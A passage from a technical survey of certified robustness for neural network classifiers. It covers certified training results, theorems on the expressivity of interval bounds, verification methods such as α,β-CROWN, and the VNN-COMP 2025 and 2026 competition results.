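| Data and radius | Method | CTBench | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| | SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
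| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| | SABR | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77 / 19.82 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 28.44 / 22.14 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| | SABR | 30.58 / 20.96 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

At the two small radii, SABR reaches higher clean accuracy than MTL-IBP but lower certified accuracy. These differences are clear on Tiny ImageNet and slight on CIFAR-10, where another SABR network reached 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy.

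At 8/255 all four methods contribute to the joint front and perform about equally well. Kaulen and colleagues recommend plain interval training at this radius when clean accuracy matters most. The results in the table suggest the opposite, since IBP has the highest certified accuracy and SABR the highest clean accuracy. But the four certified accuracies lie within about a point of each other, and repeated training runs can vary by half a point. The interval-trained network of 2018 had a certified accuracy of 32.04% at this radius, so eight years of work on the loss have added about three points. At 2/255 certified accuracy rose by over 14 points, from 50.02%.

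Even these scores are probably too high. As in most earlier work, the training settings in the main comparison were chosen by their results on the test images, which favours settings that happen to suit those images. Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. The new fronts were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. Training on fewer images may explain some of the drop.

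The evaluation also takes a lot of compute time. Verifying the SABR networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,585 hours. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced this to 227 hours and left the front unchanged. Kaulen and colleagues argue that the field should aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of using longer time limits to gain a few more certificates.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

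Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, changed the adversarial half of MTL-IBP. Their method, AD-CERT, first trains a teacher network adversarially and then trains a student of the same design with the loss

L = α L_IBP + (1 − α) KL(teacher on x, student on x_adv).

The KL divergence measures how far the student's class probabilities on the attacked image are from the teacher's probabilities on the original, and it is zero when they match. Ordinary adversarial training always favors a larger score lead for the correct class, whereas the teacher's probabilities set a finite target. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the student's scores for them should differ by log 8, about 2.08. The distillation term is no longer a lower bound on the worst-case loss, but the certificates again come from a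 complete verifier.

| Data and radius | AD-CERT, clean | AD-CERT, certified |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06 | 28.19 |

Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT has the best certified accuracy for ReLU networks in every setting they tested, but most of their baselines come from CTBench. Compared with the networks that Kaulen and colleagues retuned, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is about half a percentage point higher on CIFAR-10 but lower on Tiny ImageNet. On Tiny ImageNet, one retuned SABR network beats AD-CERT in both clean and certified accuracy, with 40.61% and 28.86% respectively, and MTL-IBP reaches 30.67% certified accuracy.

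They also compared AD-CERT with CC-DIST, which makes the student copy the teacher's internal features instead of its probabilities. In the same setup at 2/255, AD-CERT certified 65.20% of the images and CC-DIST certified 59.80%. However, both methods used settings chosen for AD-CERT. The published certified accuracy for CC-DIST is 64.60%, with a higher clean accuracy of 81.55%.

In the same paper, SortNet, a network whose outputs cannot change by more than its inputs do, has a certified accuracy of 40.39% and a clean accuracy of 54.84% at 8/255. No ReLU network in these comparisons comes close to that certified accuracy, which suggests that the radius is not the only thing limiting certified accuracy at 8/255.

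### The price in clean accuracy

CTBench uses the same design for every network, so the results of different training methods can be compared directly. All figures are percentages of test images. The adversarial training uses PGD.

| | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, clean | 91.27 | 91.27 | 47.96 |
| Adversarial training, clean | 88.67 | 78.71 | 46.78 |
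| Adversarial training, under attack | 72.41 | 35.93 | 33.16 |
| MTL-IBP, clean | 78.82 | 54.28 | 35.97 |
| MTL-IBP, under attack | 67.69 | 36.02 | 28.49 |
| MTL-IBP, certified | 64.41 | 35.41 | 27.73 |

MTL-IBP has about 12 points lower clean accuracy than ordinary training at each of the small radii and 37 points lower at 8/255. Better tuning narrows the gap. The retuned SABR networks with the highest listed clean accuracy are 9 points below ordinary training on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 6 points below on Tiny ImageNet, but still 35 points below at 8/255.

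Whether certified training is worth the loss in standard accuracy depends on how far one trusts attacks as a test of robustness. At a perturbation radius of 8/255, adversarial training matches MTL-IBP's accuracy under attack, and its accuracy on unaltered images is 24 percentage points higher. EDAC, a stronger form of adversarial training, reaches 42.48% accuracy under attack. But the verifier could not certify the adversarially trained networks on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds per image, so a better attack might still fool them.

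De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) write in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* that resistance to strong attacks is enough for many practical uses, and that the gap in performance has severely limited the use of certified training. But they also note that unseen attacks cast doubt on uncertified networks in safety-critical settings. At 2/255, a developer in such a setting might reasonably accept a loss of 10 points to get proofs for nearly two thirds of the images. The case for doing so is much weaker at 8/255, where the network misclassifies almost half of the images even without an attack.

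Interval losses can also be useful when certificates aren't needed. Fast adversarial training with one-step attacks sometimes fails suddenly, leaving a network that resists the one-step attack but almost no stronger attack. De Palma, Durand and colleagues prevented this by adding an interval loss through Exp-IBP. On shallower networks with longer training, pure interval training beat adversarial training with ten-step attacks at large radii on CIFAR-10.

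## Which networks interval analysis can certify at all

Certified accuracy at large radii has barely risen since 2018, which raises the question of whether interval bounds can certify an accurate network at all. Two theorems on this question seem to conflict. One is that every continuous function can be approximated by a ReLU network whose interval bounds are almost exact, and the other is that interval analysis fails on every ReLU network for a dataset of just three points on a line.

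### Nearly exact bounds always exist

As with polynomials, the interval bounds on a network depend on how its function is written. For example, ReLU(1 − x) − ReLU(−x) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) are the same function, which equals 1 up to x = 0, falls linearly to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. For inputs in [−1, 2], the interval rules give the bounds [−1, 2] for the difference but the exact range, [0, 1], for the nested form.

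Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved that a good form always exists, up to an error as small as one likes. Write n#(B) for the interval that IBP returns for the network n on the box B. Their theorem is this:

For every continuous function f on a closed and bounded set Γ, and every δ > 0, there is a ReLU network n such that, for every box B in Γ,

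[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ n#(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ],

where l and u are the minimum and maximum of f on B, and ⊆ means "lies inside".

The network may depend on f and δ, but the same network must work for every box. If B is a single point, the statement reduces to |n(x) − f(x)| ≤ δ, the classical result that neural networks can approximate any continuous function.

The bounds are sound for the network n, which only approximates f. In an example from Baader and colleagues, f(x) = 3x − x³ has the range [−2, 2] on [−1, 1], and interval analysis of their network for δ = 1.6 gives [−2, 1.2]. The upper bound is 0.8 below the maximum of f, which is within δ.

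They build the network in four steps:

1. Cut the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. Each slice contributes 0 where f is below it and δ/2 where f is above it, so f is its overall minimum plus the sum of the slices.
2. Lay a grid over Γ, fine enough that f changes by at most δ/2 over one grid step.
3. For each slice, take the grid boxes on which f stays above the slice, large boxes as well as single cells. For each of them, build a small network called a bump, which equals 1 on the box and falls to 0 before the next grid points.
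4. Add up the bumps of a slice, cut the sum off at 1 and multiply by δ/2. A ReLU does the cutting, since min(s, 1) = 1 − ReLU(1 − s).

A bump's interval always lies within [0, 1]. It is exactly 1 if B lies inside the bump's box and exactly 0 if B lies far enough outside. If f is well above a slice throughout B, some bump's box contains all of B, so that bump contributes exactly 1. The others contribute at least 0, and the cut-off brings the sum back to exactly 1. Step 3 needs the large boxes because, with single cells only, a B that straddles two cells would get the interval [0, 1] from both bumps, and the bounds would no longer guarantee a result of 1.

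If f is well below a slice throughout B, every bump gives exactly 0, so errors can come only from slices near l and u. They amount to at most two slices at each end, or δ.

### Three points on a line

Suppose points at −2, 0 and 2 have labels −1, +1 and −1, and a network predicts each label by the sign of its output. Boxes with radius below 1 around these points do not touch.

```
label          −1              +1              −1
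        |-------•-------|-------•-------|-------•-------|
x      −3      −2      −1       0       1       2       3
```

Mirman and colleagues proved in 2021 that no feed-forward ReLU network lets IBP certify all three labels at every radius below 1.

Robust networks for these points are easy to find, so the obstacle is the interval analysis. For example, the network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes 1 − |x|, which has the right sign on all the boxes. Its true minimum on [−r, r] is 1 − r, but interval analysis gives a lower bound of 1 − 2r, so the certificate at 0 fails when r ≥ 1/2.

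A steeper network does better. For a constant a between 0 and 1, let

n(x) = 1 − ReLU((x − a)/(1 − a)) − ReLU((−x − a)/(1 − a)).

This network equals 1 on [−a, a] and crosses zero at −1 and 1. Only one of its ReLUs is active around −2 and 2, so the bounds there are exact and certify every radius below 1. Around 0, the lower bound for a radius r > a is 1 − 2(r − a)/(1 − a), which is positive when r < (1 + a)/2.

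| a | Certified at 0 for all radii below | Lower bound at r = 0.96 | True minimum at r = 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.92 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |

Raising a brings the limit closer to 1, but no value of a reaches it, and by the theorem, no other ReLU network does either. To prove this, suppose a network certified all three points at every radius below 1. Its output would be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it would be exactly 0 at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network has the same value at two inputs, IBP's output bounds include that value for some box strictly inside the one the two inputs span. So 0 lies in n#([−r, r]) for some r below 1, and the certificate fails at that radius.

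The proof works back through the network's operations. With a single input, the failure arises at an addition. Suppose the output is y₁ + y₂, where (y₁, y₂) is (3, −3) at x = −1 and (−1, 1) at x = 1. The midpoint of the two values is 1 for y₁ and −1 for y₂, and these also add up to 0. For r close to 1, y₁ takes values close to 3 and to −1 on [−r, r], so any sound interval for it contains 1. Likewise, any sound interval for y₂ contains −1. Interval addition allows any pairing of values from the two intervals, so the output interval contains 0 even if no x gives y₁ = 1 and y₂ = −1 together.

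If y₁ has the same value at both inputs, then so does y₂, and we apply the same argument to the operations that compute them. If a ReLU gives equal outputs from different inputs, both of its inputs are at most 0, and the ReLU already outputs 0 on a slightly smaller box. The search must end at one of these cases, because x differs between −1 and 1.

In the steep network above, the two ReLUs output 0 and 1 at x = −1, and 1 and 0 at x = 1, so the midpoint of each ReLU's two values is 1/2. Their intervals reach 1/2 exactly at r = (1 + a)/2, where the certificate fails.

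The proof depends on ReLU never decreasing. If a network may use the absolute value as an elementary operation, with its own exact interval rule, interval analysis can certify 1 − |x| at all three points for every radius below 1. Mirman and colleagues note this exception, but in their preliminary experiments such functions made networks no easier to train or certify.

### Why both theorems hold

Applying the existence theorem to f(x) = 1 − |x| with δ = 0.01 gives a network whose lower bound on [−r, r] is at least 0.99 − r. The same argument works for the points −2 and 2, so the network certifies −2, 0 and 2 at every radius below 0.99. With δ = 0.001, another network certifies them at every radius below 0.999. A small enough δ reaches any limit below 1, but no single network certifies all three points at every radius below 1.

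The existence theorem allows an error of δ, so a thin strip next to each decision boundary can remain uncertified. The impossibility theorem requires certificates for boxes arbitrarily close to the boundary, where the output shrinks to 0 and no fixed positive error is small enough.

Certified accuracy is measured at a fixed radius on a finite number of images. Suppose a network is truly robust on the boxes around 8,000 test images. The correct class then has a positive minimum lead on each box, so the smallest of these 8,000 leads is also positive. If we approximate the function that gives each class's lead over its strongest rival, with δ below that smallest lead, the theorem provides a network that IBP certifies on all 8,000 images. Baader and colleagues likewise conclude that every network has an equally accurate counterpart that intervals can certify.

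Mirman and colleagues offer their theorem as an explanation for the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. The theorem alone cannot explain the gap at a fixed radius, because it does not apply when boxes of different classes are separated by some distance.

### One hidden layer is not enough

Mirman and colleagues have a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer, which applies even when wide gaps separate the boxes. The data are k points at 2, 4, …, 2k, with labels alternating between +1 and −1. The network must output each point's label exactly, and IBP must certify the box of radius α around each point. For 0 < α ≤ 1, no ReLU network with one hidden layer can do this if k ≥ ⌈2/α⌉ + 5. Nine points are therefore too many at α = 0.5, and 25 are too many at α = 0.1, where the boxes cover only a tenth of the distance between neighbouring points.

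This is because a neuron in a single layer, once it switches on, stays on for all points further in that direction. A plain zigzag between −1 and 1 has slope 1 or −1, so each turn changes the slope by 2. If all neurons switch on from left to right, the slopes of those active just before the ninth point cancel to a slope of size 1, but IBP adds their sizes, which total 15. Neurons that switch on from right to left can handle some of the turns, but the total still exceeds 2/α at one end of the row, and the interval there includes 0.

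A second hidden layer removes the limit. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, use the step

s(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x − p)/(q − p)),

which rises from 0 at p to 1 at q and is constant elsewhere. Since x occurs only once, its interval bounds are exact. Put one such step in each gap between boxes, and let the steps alternately add and subtract 2. The total is then constant on every box, so IBP returns exactly +1 or −1 for any number of points and any α below 1.

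### The size of the network, and whether training finds it

The existence theorem guarantees that a network exists but puts no practical limit on its size. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem to almost all common activation functions, including the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent. It also reduced the size of each bump from 10m − 3 ReLUs to 4m + 2, where m is the number of inputs. For a 28 × 28 image, that is 3,138 ReLUs per bump. The main difficulty is the number of bumps. A grid with ten cells per side has 55 possible intervals in each coordinate, and so 55⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or more than 10¹³⁶⁴. Each slice may need a bump for a large share of them.

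Wang and colleagues also proved that, for networks mapping [0, 1]^m into [0, 1], computing both ends of the range to within δ is NP-hard for any δ below 1/2. If δ is at least 1/2, answering 1/2 for both ends is always accurate enough. The proof turns a logical formula into a network whose maximum is above 1/2 + δ if some assignment makes the formula true, and at most 1/2 − δ otherwise. A fast method for converting any network into one with nearly exact interval bounds would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly, since one interval pass through the new network would approximate the original network's range.

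This is a worst-case result. Image classifiers may be easier than networks that encode logical puzzles, and training does not have to convert a finished network. The result therefore leaves open whether a small certifiable network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 exists, and whether gradient descent could find it. If training fails, neither theorem helps to decide between the two explanations Baader and colleagues gave in 2019, that the network lacked the capacity or that the optimiser was unsuccessful.

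### Exact bounds with intervals and with tighter methods

The 2023 paper requires the bounds to equal the true range on every box, which is stricter than allowing an error of δ. It covers continuous piecewise linear functions, the functions that ReLU networks compute. Besides intervals, it considers methods that enclose neurons with linear inequalities. For CROWN, the paper fixes the choice of lower line for unstable ReLUs. The triangle method uses the lower bounds y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x together, with the chord as the upper bound. Multi-neuron methods describe several neurons jointly.

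The table shows whether every function in a class has some ReLU network with exact bounds. The last entry comes from *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024).

| Method | Increasing or decreasing, one variable | Convex, one variable | Any, one variable | max(x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | no | no | no |
| CROWN, fixed lower line | yes | yes | left open | no |
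| Triangle | yes | yes | left open | no |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Intervals handle an increasing function because it is a sum of rising steps, which are all lowest at the same end of the box and highest at the other. They fail on |x|, which takes the same value at x and −x. A similar sign condition matters in sequence models. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) proves that boxes add no looseness from one step to the next if each step only multiplies every coordinate of the state by a nonnegative number.

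The range of max(x, y) on a box follows directly from the corners, but bounding a ReLU network that computes it can give a looser result. One such network is y + ReLU(x − y). On the unit square, x − y lies in [−1, 1], so the chord gives ReLU(x − y) ≤ (x − y + 1)/2 and the whole expression is at most (x + y + 1)/2. At (1, 1) this bound is 3/2, while the true maximum is 1. Baader, Müller and colleagues prove that every ReLU network for max(x, y) has this problem on some box. Near some point where x = y, each ReLU either switches exactly on that line or does not switch at all, and the bounds for such a network are no tighter there than those for y + ReLU(x − y). Again, the difficulty is only in getting exact bounds, because by the 2019 theorem even plain intervals can bound the maximum to within any δ.

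A multi-neuron method can treat y and ReLU(x − y) together and derive ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y on the unit square, which gives the exact bound of 1. But Mao and colleagues show that joint descriptions also have limits. In their example, the first layer maps a square of inputs to a set of pairs (u₁, u₂) that includes (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint (1, 1). The next layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose true minimum on the set is 1. Any linear inequalities that hold at both points also hold at the midpoint, where the expression is 0. Plain intervals failed because of the midpoint too. Mao and colleagues scale up such examples to make the error arbitrarily large, even for methods that jointly describe any fixed fraction of the layers short of all of them.

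They also prove that every continuous piecewise linear function has a network with exact multi-neuron bounds on a given input region, and they contrast this with the impossibility result for the triangle method. The comparison is uneven because their result concerns one region, while the triangle result concerns all boxes at once. Their network cuts the output off at its true minimum and maximum on that region, so building it requires knowing those values beforehand, and plain intervals would also be exact on a network with that cut-off. The maximum function is better evidence that multi-neuron methods can express more, because the joint description is exact there on every box.

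### Networks on real computers

All these theorems assume exact real numbers, but a computer can represent only finitely many numbers, about 2.1 billion of them between −1 and 1 in 32-bit floating point. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* that interval bounds can still be exact in this setting. For any function, even a discontinuous one, there is a floating-point network whose interval bounds on every box in [−1, 1]^d equal the minimum and maximum of the rounded function on that box.

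This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, whose proof requires the output to pass through 0 at the edge of the boxes. Floating-point numbers have gaps between them, so the output can jump from positive to negative between two neighbouring numbers. So for any robust floating-point classifier, there is a network with the same predictions whose robustness IBP can prove. The result holds even for networks without an activation function, which would be linear in exact arithmetic, because rounding errors make them nonlinear.

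Hwang and colleagues round interval endpoints to the nearest floating-point number instead of outwards, because they want to bound what the computer calculates rather than the exact real-number result. Their proof comes with Python code that builds the network, but it is an existence result and gives no way to train one. *TorchLean* (2026) provides computer-checked proofs that interval evaluation is sound in 32-bit arithmetic for the operations it supports, but does not include the full approximation theorem.

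## Tighter verification with linear bounds and splitting

α,β-CROWN, a verifier from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, bounds neurons with linear functions, which keep many of the connections between neurons that interval bounds discard. It tunes the functions to the property in question and splits the problem where they are still too loose. According to Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, it won the yearly International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) from 2021 to 2025.

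### The triangle around a ReLU

A stable ReLU is linear, so only an unstable one, whose input z lies in [l, u] with l < 0 < u, needs bounding lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line is the chord, which forms a triangle with the lower lines 0 and z.

CROWN, the method at the core of the tool, works backwards from the output. To find an upper bound, it takes these steps:

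1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each unstable ReLU by its upper line if its weight is positive and by its lower line if its weight is negative.
3. Each ReLU input is a linear function of the previous layer, so substitute that function and collect terms.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain, then maximise the resulting linear function over the box.

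The same steps give a lower bound if the lines in step 2 are swapped and step 4 minimises instead of maximising. IBP puts a new box around the values at every layer, whereas this method uses a box only for the inputs. It needs l and u for every ReLU beforehand, though. These can be computed with IBP, or by applying the same procedure to each hidden neuron as if it were an output, which gives tighter bounds but takes more computation.

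For ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on [−1, 1]², write s = x₁ + x₂ and d = x₁ − x₂. Both lie in [−2, 2], so their chords are s/2 + 1 and d/2 + 1. Adding them gives

f ≤ s/2 + d/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

Because x₂ cancels, the upper bound is 3, compared with 4 from interval propagation. The true maximum is 2. On the earlier box, with x₁ in [2, 4], both ReLUs are stable, and substitution gives 2x₁, whose exact range is [4, 8].

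### Tuning the lower slopes

α₁s + α₂d is a lower bound on f. If both slopes are 1, this equals 2x₁ and can be as low as −2, which is worse than the interval bound of 0. If both are 0, the lower bound is 0, which is exact.

CROWN uses a fixed rule to set the slope of each neuron's lower bound to 0 or 1, and sometimes neither gives a tight result. For example, ReLU(x) − x/2 equals |x|/2 on [−1, 1], so its minimum is 0. Slopes of 0 and 1 both give a lower bound of −1/2, while a slope of 1/2 gives the exact minimum.

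The α in α,β-CROWN refers to these slopes, which the tool tunes by gradient ascent. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so tuning can stop at any time. According to the developers' description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the tool optimises the bounds on hidden neurons together with those on the output. This matters in deep networks because tighter bounds on hidden neurons shrink the triangles in later layers.

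In the example, tuning cannot lower the upper bound of 3 because that bound uses only the chords. At the corner (1, 1), d and ReLU(d) are both 0, but the chord for ReLU(d) has height 1.

### Splitting on signs

To close that gap, the tool uses branch and bound. It can cut the input box, as with polynomials, but it can also split on the sign of a ReLU's input, which makes that ReLU linear on both sides. Three pieces are enough here:

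| Piece | Upper bound on f | Maximum over the box |
|---|---|---|
| s ≤ 0 | d/2 + 1 | 2 |
| s ≥ 0 and d ≤ 0 | s | 2 |
| s ≥ 0 and d ≥ 0 | s + d = 2x₁ | 2 |

The upper bound is now exact. Both splits are needed, because with s ≥ 0 alone the bound s + d/2 + 1 still reaches 3. The same splits don't tighten the plain interval bound, because when s and d both lie in [0, 2], interval addition still allows a sum of 4. Splitting the input box into quarters instead gives an upper bound of 3 with intervals and 2.5 with linear bounds.

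For the lower bound in the last piece, the conditions on s and d matter. There f equals 2x₁, whose minimum over the whole box is −2, at points that violate the conditions. The tool accounts for the conditions with multipliers, the β in its name. Since s and d are not negative in this piece, subtracting nonnegative multiples of them cannot raise the value:

f ≥ s + d − β₁s − β₂d, for any β₁, β₂ ≥ 0.

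With both multipliers at 1, the right-hand side is 0 everywhere, so the lower bound is 0 again. In this example, the verifier could also have kept the 0 it found before splitting. Gradient ascent can tune the multipliers as well as the slopes. Each piece then needs only the same backward pass, and a graphics processor can handle many pieces at once. A general-purpose solver would have to solve a separate linear programme for each piece.

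Once splitting has fixed the sign of every ReLU's input, the network is linear on each piece, and the best multipliers give the exact bound. The method is therefore complete for ReLU networks, but splitting n unstable ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ pieces.

Clip-and-Verify, a recent addition to the tool, removes the parts of a box where a bound already proves the property. Suppose we want to prove f ≤ 2.5. The bound f ≤ x₁ + 2 proves this wherever x₁ ≤ 0.5, so only x₁ in [0.5, 1] remains. There, s and d both lie in [−0.5, 2], and the new chords give f ≤ 0.8(2x₁ + 1) ≤ 2.4, which completes the proof without splitting. The developers report that the technique can cut problem size and running time by more than half on some control problems. The tool also adds linear inequalities called cutting planes and uses exact integer programming on smaller networks.

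### Affine arithmetic

Affine arithmetic also keeps track of connections between quantities, but it works forwards. It writes each quantity as

c + a₁e₁ + … + a_ne_n,

where each error term e_i lies in [−1, 1] and the same error terms appear in every quantity that depends on them. For x in [0, 1], x = 1/2 + e/2. Squaring gives x² = 1/4 + e/2 + e²/4, and so x − x² = 1/4 − e²/4. Since e² lies in [0, 1], the result lies in [0, 1/4], the exact range. The interval rules gave [−1, 1] for the same expression.

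Additions and multiplications by constants lose nothing, so a rotated square keeps its exact shape and there is no wrapping effect. Eight rotations by 45 degrees return the original square, where intervals returned a box with sides 16 times too long. Looseness enters only at nonlinear operations, each of which adds a new error term. For example, ReLU(s) with s in [−2, 2] lies between s/2 and s/2 + 1, so it becomes s/2 + 1/2 + e₃/2. Treating ReLU(d) the same way gives

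f = x₁ + 1 + e₃/2 + e₄/2,

which lies in [−1, 3]. The upper bound is as good as CROWN's, but the lower bound is worse than the interval bound, because this form requires the lower and upper lines to have the same slope.

| Method for ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | Bound |
|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 4] |
| Affine arithmetic | [−1, 3] |
| Lines, lower slopes of 1 | [−2, 3] |
| Lines, tuned slopes | [0, 3] |
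| Lines, tuned slopes and multipliers, two sign splits | [0, 2] |
| Exact range | [0, 2] |

Affine arithmetic describes sets called zonotopes. Two verifiers in the competition, PyRAT from the French research institute CEA-List and CORA from the Technical University of Munich, combine zonotopes with splitting.

### Products, sines and controllers

Linear bounds also work for operations other than ReLU, and can improve on intervals by more than they do for ReLU. For example, the small-angle approximation for a pendulum replaces sin z by z. The error is z − sin z, which the interval rules bound by [−0.841, 1] when z is in [0, 1]. On this interval, sine lies below its tangent z and above its chord 0.841z, so the error lies between 0 and 0.159z, which gives the exact range [0, 0.159].

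A product of two variables needs planes instead of lines. If x is at most b and y is at least c, then (b − x)(y − c) cannot be negative, and expanding it gives

xy ≤ by + cx − bc.

For x(1 − x) on [0, 1/2], we have y = 1 − x and b = c = 1/2, so the right-hand side is 1/4 for every x. The same argument works on [1/2, 1], so one split gives the exact maximum, 1/4. With the same split, the interval rules give an upper bound of 1/2.

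For a general curve, α,β-CROWN splits the curve's input interval at a chosen point. Unlike a ReLU, which becomes linear after one split, a sine stays curved after any number of splits, so the bounds approach the exact range but may not reach it.

Such functions appear in networks that control machines. A Lyapunov function acts like energy in that if it decreases along every path of the system, the system settles down. To prove stability, a verifier has to check this decrease over a whole region of states, which involves the controller, the equations of motion and their product with the function's derivatives. In VNN-COMP 2025, α,β-CROWN solved all 80 problems of this kind for a quadrotor drone moving in two dimensions. These problems contain no sines because their designers replaced the equations of motion with a small ReLU network. Extending the result to the original equations would also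 require bounding the error of that replacement. Another benchmark, on power grid predictions, includes sines, cosines and squares, and α,β-CROWN solved 63 of its 69 problems.

VNN-COMP tests single passes through a network. Sasaki et al. report on a companion competition for closed loops, in which the controller's output changes the state it receives next.

### VNN-COMP 2025

Eight teams entered the 2025 competition and one withdrew. The organisers ran the tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, using cloud machines of equal cost. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers scaled the scores so that each benchmark counted equally. The table shows the results for the regular track.

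| Tool | Score | Reported proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 926 | 946 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 747 | 354 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 810 | 786 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,122 | 317 |

α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 problems, or 95%, and every problem in 12 of the 16 benchmarks. This percentage is flattering, because 1,080 of the problems came from one benchmark with very small networks. SobolBox's "proofs" are not proofs in the usual sense, since the tool infers them from samples.

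Nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems in advance, so a reported proof counts as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample. In 2025 this check was unreliable. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the main scoring credited NNV with 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN with 29 counterexamples. There were 200 problems, so at least 19 were scored as having both a proof and a counterexample. NNV includes a statistical method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the false proofs. Another benchmark consisted of 50 problems with hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 of them and CORA for 18, and the main scoring counted these as correct too. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its team had designed the benchmark.

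### VNN-COMP 2026

The 2026 competition had 11 teams with 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of 3,373 regular problems. The newcomer Vibecheck came second with 3,108 and gave no incorrect answers on the regular track. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

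Some of the simpler entries give an idea of how much each technique contributes.

| Tool | Approach | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Lines, tuned slopes, splitting | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes, splitting | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| SuperSimple | Lines, tuned slopes, no splitting | 544 | 1,007 |
| Agate | Intervals, splitting of the input box | 254 | 0 |

SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline, found most of the counterexamples with an ordinary PGD attack but produced little more than a quarter of the proofs. Splitting probably accounts for much of the difference, although SuperSimple also ran without a GPU and on fewer benchmarks. Agate, an early prototype, is the closest entry to plain IBP. A bug invalidated its counterexamples and left it with a score of zero, but does not explain its low number of proofs.

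### How large a network can be

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. These are results for α,β-CROWN from 2025:

| Network | Parameters | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Residual network, Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
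| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 of 200 |

VGG-16 is the largest network whose size the competition reports list, and 17 of its 18 problems were proved. But some of these problems let only a single pixel change, which leaves most ReLUs stable. The transformers are almost 2,000 times smaller but much harder to verify, because they multiply computed quantities together and every pixel can change by up to 1/255. The shares in the last three rows are not certified accuracies, because the designers had removed the images that plain CROWN-style bounds could certify, so the remaining images are harder than average.

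Verification has become much faster on the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 neurons and five inputs each. The first attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 problems, taking at most about two minutes per problem.

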